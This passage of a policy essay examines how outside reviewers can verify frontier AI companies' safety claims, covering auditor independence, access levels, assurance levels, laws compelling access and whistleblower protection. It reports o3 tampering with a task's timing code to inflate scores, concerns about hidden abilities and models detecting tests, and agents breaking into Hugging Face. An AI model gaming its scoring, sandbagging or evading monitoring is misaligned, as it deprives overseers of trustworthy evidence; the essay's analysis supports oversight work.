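Moore and colleagues recommend that a company hire an audit firm for a fixed period of perhaps five years, during which the company can't dismiss it, and then change firms. American law requires only the lead partner to change, so the firm can keep earning fees from the same client. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years.

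The evidence on whether compulsory rotation improves audits is mixed, as supporters of the policy acknowledge. A new auditor knows less about the company. An auditor who is about to leave may also still be lenient, because a reputation for leniency can attract the next client. In Gujarat, plants had to change audit firms after three years, but auditors still wrote false reports.

Rotation would take up a lot of reviewers' time in AI, where each new reviewer may need months to understand how a company trains and monitors its models. If four verifiers rotated through three-year terms, the first would return after nine years away, when little it had learned would still apply. The ban on dismissal seems more valuable than the rotation, because a verifier with a guaranteed three-year contract could write two frank reports before it had to think about renewal.

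#### Waiting periods before changing jobs

The evidence from credit rating is also mixed. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found in a 2016 paper that analysts tended to inflate the ratings of companies they later went to work for. But Elisabeth Kempf found in 2020 that analysts who eventually left Moody's for investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues overall. The hope of a better job can encourage people to do good work, except when they are reviewing the company that might hire them.

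This suggests barring reviewers from joining a company they have just reviewed, while leaving them free to join others. In AI, even that limited ban may soon cover much of the industry. After METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, a strict 12-month rule might have shut its authors out of four of the main employers at once, and some talented people would refuse the work on those terms.

An evaluator in California would struggle to impose a waiting period on its reviewers by contract, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job. The draft of AB 1405 included a waiting period that expressly overrode that law, but the legislature removed it. A fairer version would limit the ban to senior reviewers and pay them while they wait. Paying ten people a year $300,000 each would cost $3 million, which a levy on the industry could easily cover.

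#### Second reviews

Officials need to repeat only a sample of the reviews. If six companies each had two assessments a year, checking a random 20%, as in Gujarat, would mean two or three extra reviews annually. Repeating every review would take up the time of the few good evaluators and give twice as many outsiders access to company secrets.

It matters who does the repeat checks. In a small field, reviewers may go easy on one another because they expect to be checked in turn. The accounting profession tried having firms review one another in the 1980s, which Moore and colleagues regard as a largely cosmetic reform. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the auditors' readings audited a different class of plants, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI could do repeat checks for AI, since they don't compete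 for the companies' fees. But they would need a right to enter, because at present they too depend on the companies' goodwill. Changing who pays the evaluators would not alter that.

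## What evidence reviewers can reach

A financially independent evaluator can still miss a serious fault if the company denies access to the relevant model, record or employee. For years, most outside reviewers of AI models had little more access than paying customers. They typed in requests and read the answers. Engineers call this black-box access, because the reviewer can't see how the model produces its answers.

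Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They wrote that, as far as the public knew at the time, voluntary audits of the leading private models had involved little except black-box testing. Three of the paper's writers worked at Apollo Research, which stood to gain from wider access, but most were academics.

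### From public outputs to staff

There are roughly six levels of access. Each lets a reviewer check a claim that the previous ones leave open:

| What the reviewer can use | A company's claim that the reviewer can now check |
|---|---|
| Public outputs | Our product refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. |
| The model without its usual safeguards | The model doesn't know how to make one. |
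| The model's internal workings | Our training removed that knowledge and didn't just hide it. |
| Training and testing records | We reported all our tests, including the ones that went badly. |
| Internal deployments | We monitor the AI agents in our own laboratories as closely as we say. |
| Staff | People follow our procedures even when a launch is running late. |

A reviewer who can see only a model's public outputs has to think of the requests that would expose its failures. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no dangerous answers, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a product that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 300,000 daily failures. The reviewer also learns little about how the model responds to attackers, who don't choose their requests at random. And a company that knows the test questions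 can train its model to pass the test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum every auditor should have, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works on any kind of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box testing alone isn't enough.

Companies usually surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A reviewer who can switch the filters off can find out whether the model is harmless on its own. This matters because filters sometimes fail, and someone who stole the model could run it without them.

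Reviewers with access to a model's internal workings can see its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it performs as it answers. With the weights, they can retrain the model slightly and see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Reviewers can also calculate how each small change to a request would alter the answer, which makes it much faster to find requests that break the safeguards. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this to a model with public weights and then trying the same attacks on the private models.

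Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which black-box tests can rarely do. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model flatters users by echoing their politics. If nothing in the model's internal calculations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, it probably doesn't. They acknowledge that the methods for reading these calculations are still imperfect.

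Even complete access to a model doesn't reveal how the company built and tested it. The company's records can show whether test questions leaked into the training data, or whether it ran a test five times and published the best result. They also save time, because a reviewer who knows what the company has already tested can look elsewhere.

A reviewer might examine a released model thoroughly and never learn about a more capable one that the company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors account for how a company uses its computing power. If a tenth of its chips were busy for a month and nobody can explain why, the company may have an undisclosed model or may not know what its teams are doing.

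Staff can explain what the records leave out. A release form may show that a manager approved a model, but probably not that the engineer who objected wasn't invited to the meeting. Staff testimony and records of ordinary use are also more important because models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which may make test results less reliable.

A reviewer can have some of these kinds of access without the others. METR's investigators at OpenAI read the written reasoning of agents running on an internal model, but could not run the model themselves.

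### METR's review of o3

METR is a capable evaluator, but it had little time and few records when it reviewed OpenAI's o3 model before the model's release in April 2025. The work took 15 days, and OpenAI shared only some of its internal test results, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. METR said it had only "limited access" to information about the model, which made the results hard to interpret, Jackson (2025) reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*.

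METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected the model to score higher with more work on getting the best out of it. METR's estimate was therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. A reviewer needs a maximum to show that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and a maximum takes longer to establish.

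METR found that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a task in which it had to make a piece of software run faster. In some attempts, for example, it changed the code that measured the time. This raised the possibility that the model might also hide its abilities. METR saw no sign of that in o3's answers, but according to the system card, such hiding would not necessarily be visible there, and detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

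### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a review need to know how much the reviewer could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them. Their estimates of when each level would be feasible date from January 2026:

| Level | How long it takes | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, sometimes a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some documents and interviews | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
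| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internal workings of key models; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across the company | Faults in whatever the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to every model and to training data; authority to examine any system, decision or employee | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
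| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips themselves; inspections at short notice; several independently chosen teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed that somebody would invest heavily in the necessary technology.

At the first level, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. A favourable report means that the auditor found no glaring problems in one system within a few weeks. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the reviewed model is the one customers use. This should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't trying to deceive anyone.

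An AAL-3 auditor can investigate a suspicion anywhere in the company and must get its funding from someone other than the company. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor can't trust the company at all. Brundage and colleagues compare it to arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

They placed the best current practice at AAL-1. They wanted every frontier developer to reach at least that level, and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. By their very uncertain estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. To count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. An audit costing $5 million a year would add 0.15% to that minimum, so cost is a poor excuse for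 such a company to avoid one.

The scale is useful mainly because it makes auditors say what they could have missed. But a single number can mislead, because an auditor may have good access in some respects and poor access in others. METR's work at OpenAI combined the detailed logs of a higher level with the short duration of the lowest and a list of only seven questions. Companies might also advertise a high level as a safety grade, though it measures only the auditor's confidence in the findings, which could be that the company's safeguards are terrible.

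### What the law can compel

Compelled access is a legal duty on a company to give a regulator or reviewer evidence it would prefer to withhold. The EU's AI Act gives this power to officials. Illinois's SB 315 gives it to an auditor whom the company hires, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to hired verifiers and let officials see what they found. The last column of this table covers the bill's adequacy assessments:

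| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the evidence? | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The company's auditor | The company's licensed verifier; officials on request |
| What must the company provide? | Documents, other information and access to the model | All necessary materials | Unredacted materials, records, systems and staff |
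| Can officials see the full findings? | Yes, since they commission the evaluation | No explicit right | Yes |
| What is the largest fine for refusing? | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million a day |

#### The European Union

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that developers must keep about their general-purpose models, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or to investigate "systemic risks" from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

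These powers could let officials reach most of the levels described above, but neither article mentions interviewing staff or visiting offices. It is also unclear how far the powers apply to models that a company uses only internally, because the developer's duties generally begin when it puts a model on the European market.

The Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines since 2 August 2026. The articles don't require it to announce a request or publish an evaluation. Companies may speak more freely as a result, but outsiders may not learn how often the Commission uses its powers.

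#### Illinois

An auditor in Illinois must get access to all the materials it needs, but it has to follow the company's security and confidentiality rules. Before sending the report to the state, the company may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

The state has no explicit right to the full version. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the company must describe and justify what it removed, but only in as much detail as the reasons for the redactions allow. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An attorney general who sued the company could probably obtain the report, but it would be far more useful before anything had gone wrong.

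#### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, in the version published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would give compliance auditors and licensed verifiers timely access to records, systems and staff where "reasonably necessary" for their work. A company could forbid its auditor to take notes or make copies, and could require that certain material be read only on its premises. But its restrictions on a verifier would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

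An auditor who reads 500 pages in a locked room and isn't allowed to take notes will make mistakes when writing the report from memory, and the company can use those mistakes to discredit the rest of it. A better rule would let auditors take notes but make them leave the notes on the premises.

The bill's most useful clause on access requires the verifier's report to describe any material limit on what the verifier could examine. METR had to negotiate for a similar right at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors do something similar when they decline to give a clean opinion on accounts they could not check. The risk of an unfavourable report gives a company a reason to grant access even if nobody fines it for refusing.

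The redaction rules are weaker. A company could remove material from the public version of a verifier's report if this was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". An adequacy assessment is largely about those mechanisms, so a company could argue for removing almost any criticism of them. It would have to describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had chosen to receive the reports, could ask the Under Secretary for AI Security to decide within 30 days whether a redaction went too far. The bill gives no such right to the verifier, who would know best what was missing.

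Officials could obtain a verifier's full report and supporting material, but the public could not get either through freedom of information requests. The rules for compliance audits contradict each other. One clause entitles officials to a redacted copy on request, while another requires the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress should keep the requirement to send unredacted copies.

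### Employees as a source of evidence

A right of access helps only if reviewers know what to ask for, and often only employees can tell them. Employees will say less if they think they might lose their jobs for talking.

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story, gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired for that investigation. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app, had been set to disappear.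 A week later it fired all three.

OpenAI said that the dismissed researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted at length in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, but does not explain it. The company also told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

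All three researchers dispute this and deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

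Wang says OpenAI told her the reason in her case was repeated access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem for the company.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three supposedly mishandled. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its designs, but the effect on outside reviewers is much the same whoever is right. Employees who don't know which conversation with an evaluator might get them fired are safest not talking to evaluators at all. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties.

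The researchers' letter to OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Writing such rules would take OpenAI very little effort. Anthropic has partly done this. In autumn 2026 it announced "employee-like access" for METR staff, including to offices and internal tools, and said its employees should share information with them except in certain categories.

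One of those categories is the architecture of its models, meaning their basic design. Anthropic says this kind of information has a high risk of leaking. But the fired researchers' main warning was also about architecture. They feared that companies would adopt designs that let models reason at length without writing much of it down, which would remove one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour. An evaluator who can't ask about architecture may discover such a change only after the company has built the model.

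### Whistleblower protection and its gaps

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers. Illinois copied these protections into SB 315, while New York's similar law has none, according to DLA Piper. Under California's law, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

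The law covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators, so Korbak's messages to METR would probably not have qualified, even if he had been reporting a grave danger. Balesni's discussions with a board member and a senior executive might have qualified.

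Contractors are a more obvious gap. SB 53 would probably not protect a contractor's worker who noticed a mistake like the one that connected Anthropic's test to the internet, because that worker would not be an employee of the developer. It probably would not protect the Accenture staff working inside Anthropic either. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

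Former employees can't lose their jobs, but a company can sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement or threaten to take back their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees, so a court might have to decide whether it protects them.

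A 2016 federal law fills part of the gap. Anyone, including a contractor or former employee, may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. The law protects them from a trade secrets suit but not from retaliation, and much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal. The European Union's broader whistleblower directive covers contractors, their workers and former staff, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

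The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an engineer, report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports would be optional. This is backwards, because companies are least likely to report the incidents they want to hide. Congress could require officials to review the public's reports too. States could add registered auditors and licensed verifiers to the people to whom employees can safely report.

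### The companies' reasons for withholding evidence

AI companies have reasons to keep outsiders away from their most sensitive material. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. An evaluator who works with several developers could also accidentally carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. The theft of a model could be dangerous as well as expensive.

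Giving evaluators access also carries legal risks. Anything a company shares with them might later appear in a lawsuit against the company. Training data may contain personal information that privacy law protects. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic would have needed a licence before an evaluator's foreign staff could use them.

Having reviewers work on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, answers many of the security objections. Companies can also let reviewers test a model remotely without letting them copy its weights. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one. They also doubt that auditors are the greatest danger to trade secrets, since developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

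If on-site reviewers use the company's machines, the company may be able to watch which files they open and which questions they test. It could then fix only the problems those tests cover, or train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that the company can't observe. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out technology for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

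#### Bank examiners

Banks hold secrets as valuable as those of AI companies, and government examiners routinely read them. American examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Regulators have long kept full-time teams inside the largest banks. A federal examiner who leaks a trade secret commits a crime.

A company that shows its lawyers' confidential advice to an outsider usually risks having to show it to opponents in court. But Congress lets banks give such documents to their regulators without losing the right to withhold them from anyone else. A similar rule for licensed AI verifiers would remove one of the better reasons AI laboratories have for withholding documents.

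Access has not made bank supervision reliable. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners found many of the problems, but their superiors did not force the bank to fix them quickly enough.

#### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require a plant to give inspectors office space and, once they meet the site's security and safety requirements, the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The commission limits how many years an inspector can stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't become too close to the people they watch.

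Nuclear inspectors have the kind of access Anthropic has offered METR, but theirs is required by law and has no list of excluded subjects. Placing inspectors in an AI laboratory would be easier in some ways, since they would need a desk and a login rather than protection from radiation. It would be harder in other ways, because an AI company may change its models and monitoring every week, whereas a reactor's design changes little over decades. An inspector who left could also start a rival AI company, while a former nuclear inspector couldn't start a rival power plant.

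The inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had all this access, yet they missed one of the worst safety failures in the industry's recent history. Leaking acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Workers discovered the hole during repairs in 2002. The Government Accountability Office later concluded that the commission should have found the corrosion. The commission's staff knew that acid was leaking but did not recognise how much damage it could do.

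## Whether checking procedures finds dangers

Access helps little if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. From 2028, Illinois will require audits that check whether each company follows the safety framework it wrote for itself, but not whether that framework would prevent a disaster.

### How a rule becomes a checklist

Legislators usually write a safety rule to prevent a particular harm, but inspectors can rarely measure the risk of that harm directly. For example, an inspector can't look up the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but can check whether the company has a weapons policy, whether a manager signed it and whether the tests it lists took place. So inspectors ask for documents, companies get better at producing them, and both start to treat a complete file as the goal.

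Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described this process in *The Audit Society* (1997), after Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't check all of an organisation's work, so they mostly check its system for controlling the work. The organisation then needs records that an auditor can read, and its staff put their effort into producing them. If something goes wrong, complete records protect managers and auditors better than a frank discussion of the risks would, because the managers can show that they followed the procedure and the auditors can show that they checked.

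Power's book is mostly argument and example. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, had more data on a similar process in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but specified little about what employers had to do. By Edelman's account, employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers spread these between companies. Judges eventually began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. In 2011 Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference had grown over time.

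The opinions show what judges accepted but don't measure how much discrimination took place, so they don't prove the structures were useless. Some of the structures probably helped. A 2006 study of 708 American workplaces by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found that employers who made particular people responsible for diversity went on to have more women and Black people in management. Diversity training, which is easier to document, had little effect.

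Lawyers are already doing for AI what Edelman described. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers prepare for audits by appointing a chief AI safety officer, giving a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk and writing down how staff should escalate incidents. These may all be good ideas, but the firm is telling clients what will satisfy an auditor before anyone knows which of them make a model safer. Courts could also come to rely on audits, since California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant evidence in lawsuits against developers.

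### What Illinois will audit

The law, SB 315, requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The company chooses the thresholds. Once a year, an auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the law, which also requires the company to follow its own framework.

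*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls this requirement relatively modest and defends it partly for that reason, since experts still disagree about how to measure safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

An invented example shows how a weak framework can pass:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
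| What the framework promises | 40 tests before staff use a new model, and no release if outside experts can break its safeguards in under 100 hours | "Appropriate" tests, whose results managers will consider |
| What the company does | Runs 39 tests on time and one a month late; the experts need 150 hours | Runs four tests; the experts need two hours; managers consider this and release the model |
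| What the auditor reports | One deviation | No deviations |

Company A is much safer but gets the worse report. Its lawyers will probably suggest promising less next year. Illinois allows this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Companies sometimes revise their promises shortly before they would have to meet them. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its framework so that the security standard it was about to adopt no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed the change, and the old promise may have been unrealistic. But a compliance auditor would have measured the company against the new wording whether or not the change was justified.

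Two parts of the Illinois law could take an auditor beyond the checklist. The audit must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Kalev and colleagues' results suggest that this is worth assessing, provided the auditor finds out whether the safety chief has ever stopped anything. The section that the auditor has to check also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could ask whether Company B misled the public when it called its model safe. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an auditor who wants the contract again next year has little reason to pursue the question.

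### How California and New York dropped their audits

Two larger states considered compulsory audits before Illinois and dropped them. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire auditors. Its successor, SB 53, did not at first, but in July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee agreed to amendments that added annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. According to John Bennett's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its safety practices. The Illinois law lacks the second check, which Company B would have failed.

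By 5 September, the bill no longer included the audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists their removal among changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It is unclear who asked for which changes. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic had given technical assistance.

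New York's RAISE Act had stronger audit requirements when it was introduced in March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required annual audits from the day the law took effect and let the attorney general read the full reports. It also required a developer's protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

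The legislature dropped the audits and that test of specificity before it passed the bill in June. NYU Stern and Bennett describe the audits as part of the bill that passed, but the New York State Senate's text of that version has no audit clause. The passed bill still barred developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

That ban was dropped from the bill in December. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53, and legislators negotiated some stricter measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited a person familiar with the talks who said the ban was among the provisions removed.

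The ban on unreasonable risk may have been a bigger loss than the audits. Anyone who checks compliance with such a ban has to ask how risky the model is. Illinois revived the audits seven months later without a similar ban, so its auditors can check compliance without asking how risky the model is.

### When a company and its critics read a framework differently

Even a specific promise can be hard to audit if the company and its critics disagree about what it means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as "High" in cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

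According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently for long periods. The company said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

OpenAI's staff may always have intended its reading. But a company that clarifies a promise when it releases the model in question is deciding for itself what its own rule requires of that model. SB 53 forbids large developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, but it has the same good-faith exception as the Illinois law, and ambiguous wording makes that exception easier to use.

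A more serious dispute followed the Hugging Face break-in. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project both told Fortune (2026) that the attacking model seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, OpenAI is supposed to have certain safeguards in place before it develops the model further. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the classification.

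In the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if it can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which supports the critics. An auditor would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended, and whether agents that choose their own target count as having been given a goal. OpenAI has called the attack evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls when safeguards are inadequate, but that doesn't commit it to rating the model Critical.

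The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims that companies consistently put releasing a model ahead of these commitments when the two conflict. The group looks for violations, so it is more likely to notice a broken promise than a model that a company quietly delayed. Its examples are better evidence that frameworks are hard to enforce than of how often companies ignore them.

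California's suit against OpenAI has so far avoided these arguments about wording. The Los Angeles Times reported the grounds as public nuisance and unfair business practices, and the state could win on either without proving that OpenAI broke its own framework.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required AI audits for longer than any other government. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

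The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.5. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, though the employer may be breaking older discrimination laws. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks good workers.

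Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such tool. The researchers called this "null compliance".

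Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with embarrassing results may have decided that the law didn't cover them.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators failed to direct 75% of them to the department. Officials had reviewed 32 companies and had the relevant documents, but mostly didn't recognise the problems. They found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

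Illinois will probably avoid null compliance because officials will know whose audits to expect. Its law applies to developers above fixed thresholds of computing power and revenue, and they must file disclosure statements starting in January 2027. Officials may still repeat the city's other mistake of accepting documents that a more skilled reader would question.

### The Nimrod safety case

Illinois could require auditors to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, but a safety assessment can also become a paper exercise. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had a safety assessment for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel most likely reached a hot-air duct and ignited.

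The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team produced it between 2001 and 2005, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the work was riddled with errors, missed the main dangers and lost the best chance of preventing the accident. It went wrong in several ways:

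- Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe and that they only had to document this.
- BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. It had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.
- QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.
- A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, but nobody used the incident to re-examine the safety case properly.

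The dangerous combination of fuel and hot air fell within one of the listed hazards, but nobody analysed it properly. A reviewer who checked only that the safety case existed, covered the whole aircraft and carried the right signatures would have approved it.

Anyone could have seen without hindsight that a large share of the hazards were still open. Haddon-Cave did know which hazard had mattered, though, and knowing that makes any earlier document look worse. He recommended calling these documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger rather than assume safety. He also wanted them to be short and written by people who knew the equipment.

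AI companies now publish similar safety arguments. METR criticised one of them, an Anthropic risk report, providing the kind of scrutiny that QinetiQ was supposed to provide for the Nimrod. AI developers have less excuse for assuming that their product is safe, because a new model doesn't have the Nimrod's 30-year record.

### When checklists save lives

Checklists can work very well. Airline pilots have relied on them for decades. In the best-known medical study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009, Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist in operating theatres at eight hospitals around the world. Staff had to confirm the patient's identity aloud, check whether antibiotics were due and count the sponges before closing. Deaths and complications both fell sharply.

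Ontario then pressed its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists and made them publish how often they used them. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues reported in the same journal that this had made little measurable difference:

| | Eight-hospital study (2009) | Ontario study (2014) |
|---|---|---|
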